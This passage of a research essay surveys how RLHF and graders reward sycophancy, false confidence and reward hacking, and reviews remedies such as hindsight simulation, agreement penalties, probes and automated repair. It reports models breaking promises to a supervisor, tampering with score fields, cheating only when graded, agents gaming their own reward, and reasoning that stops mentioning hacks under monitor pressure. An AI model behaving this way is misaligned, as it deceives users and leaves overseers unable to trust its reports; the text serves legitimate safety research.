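The documents have to describe a conflict between what the grader prefers and what users want. If they described only the grader's preference, a model might adopt the style because it inferred that users wanted it too. Stating the preferences in a prompt would work less well, because a capable model might suspect a test.

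Højmark and colleagues applied the method to four checkpoints from a reinforcement learning run for OpenAI's o3 that trained capabilities and included no safety training. On average across 14 coding tests, later checkpoints sided more with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and, as a control, fictional European regulations. Their choices changed comparatively little in conflicts that did not involve the grader. The increase was clear on some tests and uncertain on others.

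The researchers then put honesty in conflict with finishing a task. In one coding test, the model has to promise a supervisor that it will not use a file-editing tool, but it can complete the task only by using it. In each version of the documents, OpenAI's leadership wanted the opposite of what the grader rewarded. The table shows how often the model broke its promise:

| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing | Grader rewards honesty | Gap |
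| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint already broke its promise about 87% of the time before it saw any documents, so learning that the grader rewarded finishing the task changed little. Learning that the grader rewarded honesty, however, made the model far more honest. A second test, in which the model could falsify records for regulators, produced a similar pattern. Good behavior in an evaluation may therefore depend on the model expecting a reward for it.

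The researchers checked their method on models deliberately trained to please either the grader, OpenAI's leadership or users. It worked well on the models trained to please the grader or leadership. The model trained to please users still sided slightly with the grader on three of four tests, perhaps because that training had not fully overcome the original model's tendencies. The method also covers only the situations tested, nearly all coding tasks. Højmark and colleagues suggest that a chatbot trained with RLHF might respond most to beliefs about its grader in conversation.

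Reward-seeking could lead to power-seeking, but it is not itself power-seeking. A model that breaks a promise in order to pass a test gains no lasting resources or protection from shutdown, and its only goal may be a high score on that task. However, a model that sought high scores over a long period could gain by controlling the process that assigns them, and Højmark and colleagues warn that an extreme reward-seeker might try to seize that process. Reward-seeking could also involve power-seeking if it were a form of deceptive alignment that protects another goal.

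The model would side with the grader in all of these cases, so the experiment cannot distinguish between them. It therefore does not establish a step that Ngo and colleagues' argument requires, from seeking approval for an answer to seeking influence over a period of years.

The experiment also provides little evidence about RLHF. It compares early and late stages of training for capabilities, and the documents described an automatic grader of code. Human raters might encourage the same tendency, since a model can also earn reward by working out what they like. But they might be harder to predict than a set of tests, and the experiment did not measure this.

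### Training with loopholes

*Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training*, a paper from the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, tested what models learn when a reward is easy to exploit. It used four training environments with hidden weaknesses, which the models were not told to use. Models learned to behave safely only in situations that looked like tests, to overstate how likely their answers were to be correct, to copy text that raised an automatic score, and to alter an exposed score field.

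Altering the score field is the closest of these to power-seeking, because it gave the model control over its own evaluation. But the environment made that field accessible, and changing a number there doesn't require a plan to gain influence elsewhere. The other three are forms of reward hacking, and two of them resemble the convincing falsehoods and overconfidence described earlier.

Ordinary performance scores sometimes stayed the same or improved while a model was learning to cheat, so a developer watching only those scores could miss the cheating. The habits carried over to other tasks only to a limited extent, but they could spread to other models through supervised fine-tuning on the cheating model's answers. In several cases, a habit was harder to remove when a model had learned it through reinforcement learning than when it had learned it by imitation.

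The study tests the effects of reinforcement learning directly, but it uses rewards that the researchers made exploitable instead of human ratings. It shows that a model can learn to tamper with its reward when training makes this easy. Whether RLHF creates such opportunities depends on what raters can see and what the model can change. A chatbot that only writes answers can influence its raters but cannot edit their ratings.

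## Ways to stop the reward from favoring agreement and false confidence

A reward model that fits people's judgments perfectly will reproduce their biases, so the most direct remedy is to improve the judgments. Developers can also correct the reward afterward, replace the human raters, or repair the finished model.

### Helping raters find errors

Bluffing increases a model's reward only when raters miss enough errors, so helping raters catch more of them makes honesty more rewarding. Developers can give raters more time, show them a critique written by a second model, or have two models argue for opposite answers. More time helps only when raters have access to the evidence. Wen and colleagues' evaluators would probably have exposed some of the invented quotations if they had been given more than three minutes per question, but the users of Williams and colleagues' booking assistant could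 not have found the hidden error message however long they looked.

A model in a debate is rewarded for exposing its opponent's false claims, so it can bring the rater evidence against them. Arnesen and colleagues found that training models to debate each other made their judge more accurate, while training a model to argue alone brought no clear improvement. However, a model that critiques or debates may miss the same errors as the rater, or raise plausible objections to a correct answer. A rater who cannot check the answer may also be unable to check the objections.

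### Rating advice after the outcome

*RLHS*, the project that trained the models for Liang and colleagues' simulated shop, proposes collecting ratings after raters have seen what the advice led to, because some advice looks good until people act on it. Waiting for real outcomes is slow, and letting people act on bad advice to get a rating raises ethical problems, so the method, called hindsight simulation, has a language model simulate the outcome. A simulated customer talks with the assistant, decides whether to buy a product, learns whether it meets the customer's requirement, and only then gives feedback.

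The difference between the two kinds of rating can be written as

$$V_{\text{immediate}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim b}\left[U(s,a)\right] \qquad\qquad V_{\text{hindsight}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim w}\left[U(s,a)\right]$$

Here *a* is what the customer does after the conversation, *s* is the true state of the world, such as whether a television has 8K resolution, and *U* is how well the action turns out in that state. In an immediate rating, *s* comes from the customer's beliefs *b*, which the assistant can influence. In a hindsight rating, *s* comes from a simulator's beliefs *w*, which are independent of the conversation as long as the simulator does not see it.

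Suppose a television lacks 8K resolution, and a purchase is worth 1 point if the television has it and −1 if it doesn't. A false assurance leaves the customer 90% sure that the television has 8K, so buying it appears to be worth 0.8 points. After an honest answer, the customer doesn't buy it, which is worth 0. Immediate ratings therefore favor the false assurance, while an accurate simulator scores it −1.

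Even when the simulator is wrong, the assistant has no incentive to mislead it, because nothing the assistant tells the customer changes *w*. But the simulator's mistakes can still reward a bad answer. If the simulator assigns a 60% probability to the television having 8K resolution, the false assurance is worth 0.2 points and again scores higher than the honest answer.

The researchers trained Llama models to advise on shopping, restaurants and university courses, using 10,000 comparisons for each. With immediate feedback, customers' satisfaction rose during training while the true value of their decisions fell. With hindsight feedback, both improved. They then tested two versions of Llama 3 8B on 200 people in 10 shopping scenarios. Each person received a requirement, questioned one of the assistants, and decided whether to buy.

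| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained with hindsight |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Satisfaction before learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True value of the decision (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

Buying nothing counts as 0, so the first assistant's customers would, on average, have done better not to buy. Their satisfaction before they learned the outcome did not reflect this.

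The training also carried over somewhat to other tasks. On a standard test of sycophancy, where lower scores are better, the original model scored 68.5%, the version trained on immediate feedback 70.0% and the hindsight version 66.7%. The gains on hallucination were larger.

The shop suits the method unusually well because a table of product features shows whether the customer got what they wanted. A simulator can reveal much less about whether someone should leave a partner or change careers. *RLHS* acknowledges that a simple simulation may not capture long chains of cause and effect.

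Using real outcomes would avoid the simulator's mistakes, but if the rating comes a year after the advice, a chatbot can gain by keeping up a deception until then, as Cotra's imagined financial adviser did.

### The smallest penalty that stops agreement from rising

A developer who cannot get better judgments can instead change the reward fitted to the existing ones. Shapira and colleagues derive a correction for prompts in which the user holds a false belief. They require that the trained policy agree with the user no more often than the starting policy did. Of the policies that meet this requirement, they choose the one closest in KL divergence to the policy that ordinary RLHF would produce, in order to preserve as much as possible of what the model learns in training.

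To find this policy, let *q* be how often a candidate policy π agrees with the user, and *q*_β how often the ordinary RLHF policy π_β does. The distance between the two policies splits into three parts:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_\beta) = \mathrm{KL}(q\|q_\beta) + q\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi^{1}\|\pi^{1}_\beta) + (1-q)\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi^{0}\|\pi^{0}_\beta)$$

The first part compares only the two rates of agreement. The other two compare the mix of answers within the agreeing group (marked 1) and within the corrections (marked 0). Keeping each mix as RLHF left it makes those two parts zero. If RLHF raised agreement above the starting rate *p*, the first part is then smallest when *q* falls back to *p* and no further.

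Subtracting a fixed amount λ from the reward of every agreeing answer has precisely this effect, because it scales down the whole group and leaves the proportions inside it alone. Let *m*₁ be the average weight *e*^(βr) of the starting policy's agreeing answers and *m*₀ that of its corrections. The odds of agreement after training are

$$\frac{q}{1-q} = \frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{m_1}{m_0}\,e^{-\beta\lambda}$$

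Setting *q* equal to *p* gives the penalty:

$$\lambda^* = \max\left\{0,\; \frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{m_1}{m_0}\right\}$$

In the prime-number example, every agreeing answer scores 0.5 points above every correction, so the ratio of their weights is *e*^(0.5β). A penalty of 0.5 on agreeing answers cancels this advantage at any β. At β = 2, the penalty keeps agreement at 30%, when it would otherwise rise to 54%.

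When the scores vary, the penalty needed depends on the pressure, β. In the earlier case, corrections always score 1, one agreeing answer in ten scores 3 and the other nine score 0. At β = 0.5, training already reduces agreement, so no penalty is needed. At β = 2, the penalty needed is about 0.86 points.

That case also shows a limit of the correction. With the penalty at β = 2, the model still agrees 30% of the time, but nearly all of those answers now come from the high-scoring tenth. If they score well because they argue persuasively for the false claim, persuasive falsehoods have risen from 3% to 29% of all answers. The penalty controls how often a model agrees, but not how persuasively it does so. It also does not remove the agreement that pretraining and supervised fine-tuning already produced.

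Calculating a separate penalty for every prompt would take a lot of computation, and the values might not suit new prompts. Shapira and colleagues therefore also derive a single penalty for all prompts that contain false beliefs. It keeps average agreement from rising, although agreement can still rise on some prompts if it falls on others. They have not trained a model with either kind of penalty.

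### A penalty from inside the reward model

Papadatos and Freedman (2024), in *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*, had already tested a related penalty. They trained a linear probe, a very simple classifier, to recognize sycophantic answers from the internal activity of a reward model while it read them. The probe gives each answer a sycophancy score *S*, and the corrected reward is

$$\hat{r}(x,y) = r(x,y) - \lambda\, S(x,y)$$

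They chose λ so that, among answers to the same request, the penalty varied three quarters as much as the original reward, so the original reward still had more influence.

Their test used requests for feedback on 300 poems. An open language model wrote up to 32 answers to each request, and best-of-N selection kept the highest-scoring one. They measured sycophancy as how often the feedback became more positive when the user claimed to like the poem, minus how often it did when the user claimed to dislike it. As N grew, this difference increased with the original reward and decreased with the corrected one.

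Shapira and colleagues cite this as empirical support for their single penalty, but Papadatos and Freedman did not use the formula for λ, and they tested agreement with a user's taste in poetry rather than with a false belief. They also tested only best-of-N selection, which does not change the policy itself, and left the question of whether the penalty harms other qualities for later work. Such a probe may partly detect a cheerful tone, which may also have been part of the sycophancy direction that Yang, Zehr and colleagues found. If so, the penalty could make a model colder without making it less sycophantic.

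### What happens when the detector misses something

Both penalties need a detector of agreement, and the model can learn to exploit the detector's mistakes. People often express agreement through implication or omission. An answer to the question about 2,047 could list the real primes in the pattern, 3, 7, 31 and 127, and let the user wrongly conclude that 2,047 is also prime. Shapira and colleagues warn that a detector will have trouble distinguishing soft endorsement from neutrality.

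Suppose the starting policy agrees openly in 27% of its answers and implicitly in 3%, and the detector catches only open agreement. All agreeing answers have the same 0.5-point advantage, and open agreement receives the 0.5-point penalty.

| Optimization pressure β | Open agreement | Implied agreement | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 (no training) | 27% | 3% | 30% |
| 2 | 26% | 8% | 33% |
| 8 | 10% | 63% | 73% |

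At β = 8, a developer who measured the result with the same detector would see agreement fall from 27% to 10%, even though the true rate had more than doubled. Similarly, when Williams and colleagues filtered out false booking confirmations in an experiment with simulated users, their assistant learned to talk users out of booking. Developers need a different detector, or human reviewers, to check the trained model.

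The opposite mistake is to penalize agreement with users who are right. Shapira and colleagues' penalty applies only when the user's belief is false, so a person or program must first judge whether it is. Suppose a user correctly believes that 2,047 is composite, the model agrees in 90% of its answers, and all the answers score equally before any penalty. Wrongly applying the 0.5-point penalty at β = 2 would lower the agreement rate to 77%. A model trained this way would contradict correct users more often, which raters might mistake for independence.

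### Forecasting the effect of an edit

Developers usually learn whether a change to the reward works only after an expensive training run. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training*, show that a much cheaper calculation can predict a good deal of the result. The developer samples about 16 answers per prompt from the current policy, scores them with the old and new reward models, and computes

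$$\text{change in a feature} \approx \kappa\;\mathbb{E}_x\left[\mathrm{Cov}_x\left(f,\; r_{\text{new}} - r_{\text{old}}\right)\right]$$

where *f* measures the feature, such as the number of headings, and κ reflects how far training moves the policy. This is the covariance rule for weak optimization pressure, applied to the difference between two rewards.

The researchers built eight edited reward models that valued headings and bold text, lists, closing summaries and links to resources differently from the original. They fixed their forecasts before training a 1.7-billion-parameter model from six starting points. Answer length ran out of control under two of the edits, so the main analysis covers the other six. After 200 training steps, the forecast direction was correct in all 20 cases where the forecast was consistent across starting points, and the forecast explained 82% of the variation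 in headings, lists and length.

A simpler forecast, based on how much the score fell when the researchers deleted a feature from an answer, explained 50%. It failed almost completely on length. Rewarding headings more also raises the scores of the long answers that contain them, so answers grow longer even though the reward for length itself hasn't changed. A penalty on agreement could likewise affect warmth or brevity if the model's answers tend to be warmer or briefer when they agree with the user.

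Predicting whether an edit improves quality was harder. Wang and colleagues compared the reward in training with the scores of two stronger reward models. For the first 30 steps, their forecast ranked the edits almost perfectly by how much they narrowed the gap between the training reward and those scores. By step 200, the true ranking had roughly reversed, so anyone choosing edits from a short trial run would have chosen the wrong ones. The ranking did not reverse when they used reward models trained on more data or built on a different language model.

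The policy moved furthest after edits that lowered the value of headings, and by the end it had moved two to three times as far as forecast. An agreement penalty also lowers the value of a feature, so its effect might be among the harder ones to predict. Wang and colleagues did not test agreement, and their results come mainly from formatting in one small model.

Such forecasts do not explain which training pressures make a trait more common. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics*, published in December 2026, introduces a framework for measuring them.

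### Written principles and AI judges

Shapira and colleagues interpret their theory as support for using feedback from sources other than human raters, such as a model's judgments based on written rules. A rule can require the model to ignore whether an answer flatters the user, and fatigue won't affect how the model applies it. This approach may already have helped Anthropic, which used Claude as the grader in training on relationship advice.

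But AI judges are also biased, in some ways more than people. The commercial models that Bharadwaj and colleagues tested chose flattering answers more often than people did, and the reward models in Leng and colleagues' study favored answers with high stated confidence.

In the shop experiments, Llama 3.1 70B played the customer and supplied the feedback instead of human raters, and the assistants still learned to make false claims. The judge's lack of information about the product was enough to cause this. Replacing people with a model helps if the model can check more than they do, for example by factoring 2,047 every time, but giving it a principle that favors honesty does not give it the facts it lacks.

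### Automatic checks

Automatic checks remove the rater's bias from the reward, but they work mainly for mathematics and code. Much of the measured sycophancy occurs in tasks that have no comparable check, such as feedback on a poem, advice about a marriage or a judgment on a contested moral question.

Training on tasks with checkable answers also does not reliably reduce sycophancy on tasks without them. OLMo 3 agreed with users' opinions more often after its last stage of training, which used checkable rewards. Checks that give no credit for "I don't know" encourage guessing unless wrong answers lose points.

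Checks can also have loopholes. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* reports on a benchmark from the security startup Gray Swan that measures how often AI agents pass a check without doing the task. Across 25 scenarios, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated 0.8% of the time and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 cheated 4.1% of the time, while models from several other companies cheated more than 10% of the time. The best models seldom cheated in these scenarios, but agents may meet such opportunities many times a day.

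Bad checks can also teach a model to misbehave only when it is being graded. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes an Anthropic experiment from August 2026 in which Richard Qi and colleagues trained a version of Claude on the worst automatically graded tasks they could find. The model learned to cheat on graded tasks but behaved no worse than the ordinary version elsewhere. For example, it refused to help with a terrorist plot unless the researchers told it that it would be graded and made the grader clearly visible. Automatic checks can therefore train a model to seek the grader's approval instead of a human rater's.

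### Repairing a trained model

Developers can retrain a model to remove a problem instead of changing the reward that caused it. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, gave this job to AI agents running on Claude Opus 4.8, which worked on ten failures in open models with roughly 2 to 7 billion parameters. The failures included giving in to a user's mistaken belief, answering confidently without knowing, and taking harmful or covert actions to gain an advantage.

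Each agent read earlier research, proposed a method, trained the model for about 30 minutes on one graphics processor and received its scores on three to five benchmarks. The overall score was the geometric mean of the improvements, so a method had to improve every benchmark to score above zero. The agents could not copy answers from a stronger model, and the researchers rejected methods that clearly damaged mathematics, general knowledge or instruction-following.

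For all ten failures, the highest-scoring method also improved results on a benchmark that the agents had never seen. The gains carried over to models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large and, in almost every case, to longer conversations in which another model probed for the failure. Results from working on a single benchmark did not generalize.

Nearly all the methods for reducing sycophancy trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, and they left much of the sycophancy in place. In two runs used as baselines for simplified versions of the system, the best methods closed 23% and 29% of the gap to a perfect score.

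The agents' best methods also beat the best ideas from 28 experienced safety researchers, who had up to eight hours each. The agents had an advantage, since they tested about 150 methods per failure and kept the best, while the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing a result. Some agents hacked their own reward, cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting the same method to try to get a higher score by chance.

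In a separate test, Claude Sonnet 5 designed training data for an early version of Opus 4.8 that had not received most of Anthropic's alignment training. After training on about 2,400 examples, the model scored 65% on an audit covering all ten failures, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released.

Chen and colleagues did not test whether the repairs last through extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks. If later training rewards agreement again, it can increase whatever agreement remains, though a lower starting rate keeps the final rate lower. With a reward gap of 0.5 points in favor of agreement at β = 2, an agreement rate that a repair had cut to 10% would rise to 23%, while a rate of 30% would rise to 54%.

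The approach also needs a benchmark that measures the failure correctly. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) warns that on tasks people find hard to supervise, AI agents could produce convincing safety research with serious errors that nobody notices. Developers would then trust a fix that had failed, much as Wen and colleagues' evaluators were sometimes confident in wrong answers.

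### When training changes only the words

An example from Google shows how training can remove the signs of a problem without fixing it. To estimate what happens when training puts pressure on a model's written reasoning, Google analyzed a small existing training run that was not part of any production model.

*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes results from Google's safety report on its Gemini 4 Argon model. During training, terms related to reward hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, but features of the solutions that suggest reward hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the model carried out without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the reasoning was no longer visible, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which suggests that direct pressure on the reasoning caused the decline.

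Someone reading only the reasoning would have thought the model was improving. A penalty on agreement carries the same risk if its detector responds to phrases such as "you're right", because the model can drop the phrase and still agree with the claim.

*Gemini 4 Argon*, by thezvi, quotes Google's stated policy of avoiding training directly against the systems that monitor its models' reasoning. Google instead uses what those monitors find to close loopholes in its training tasks.
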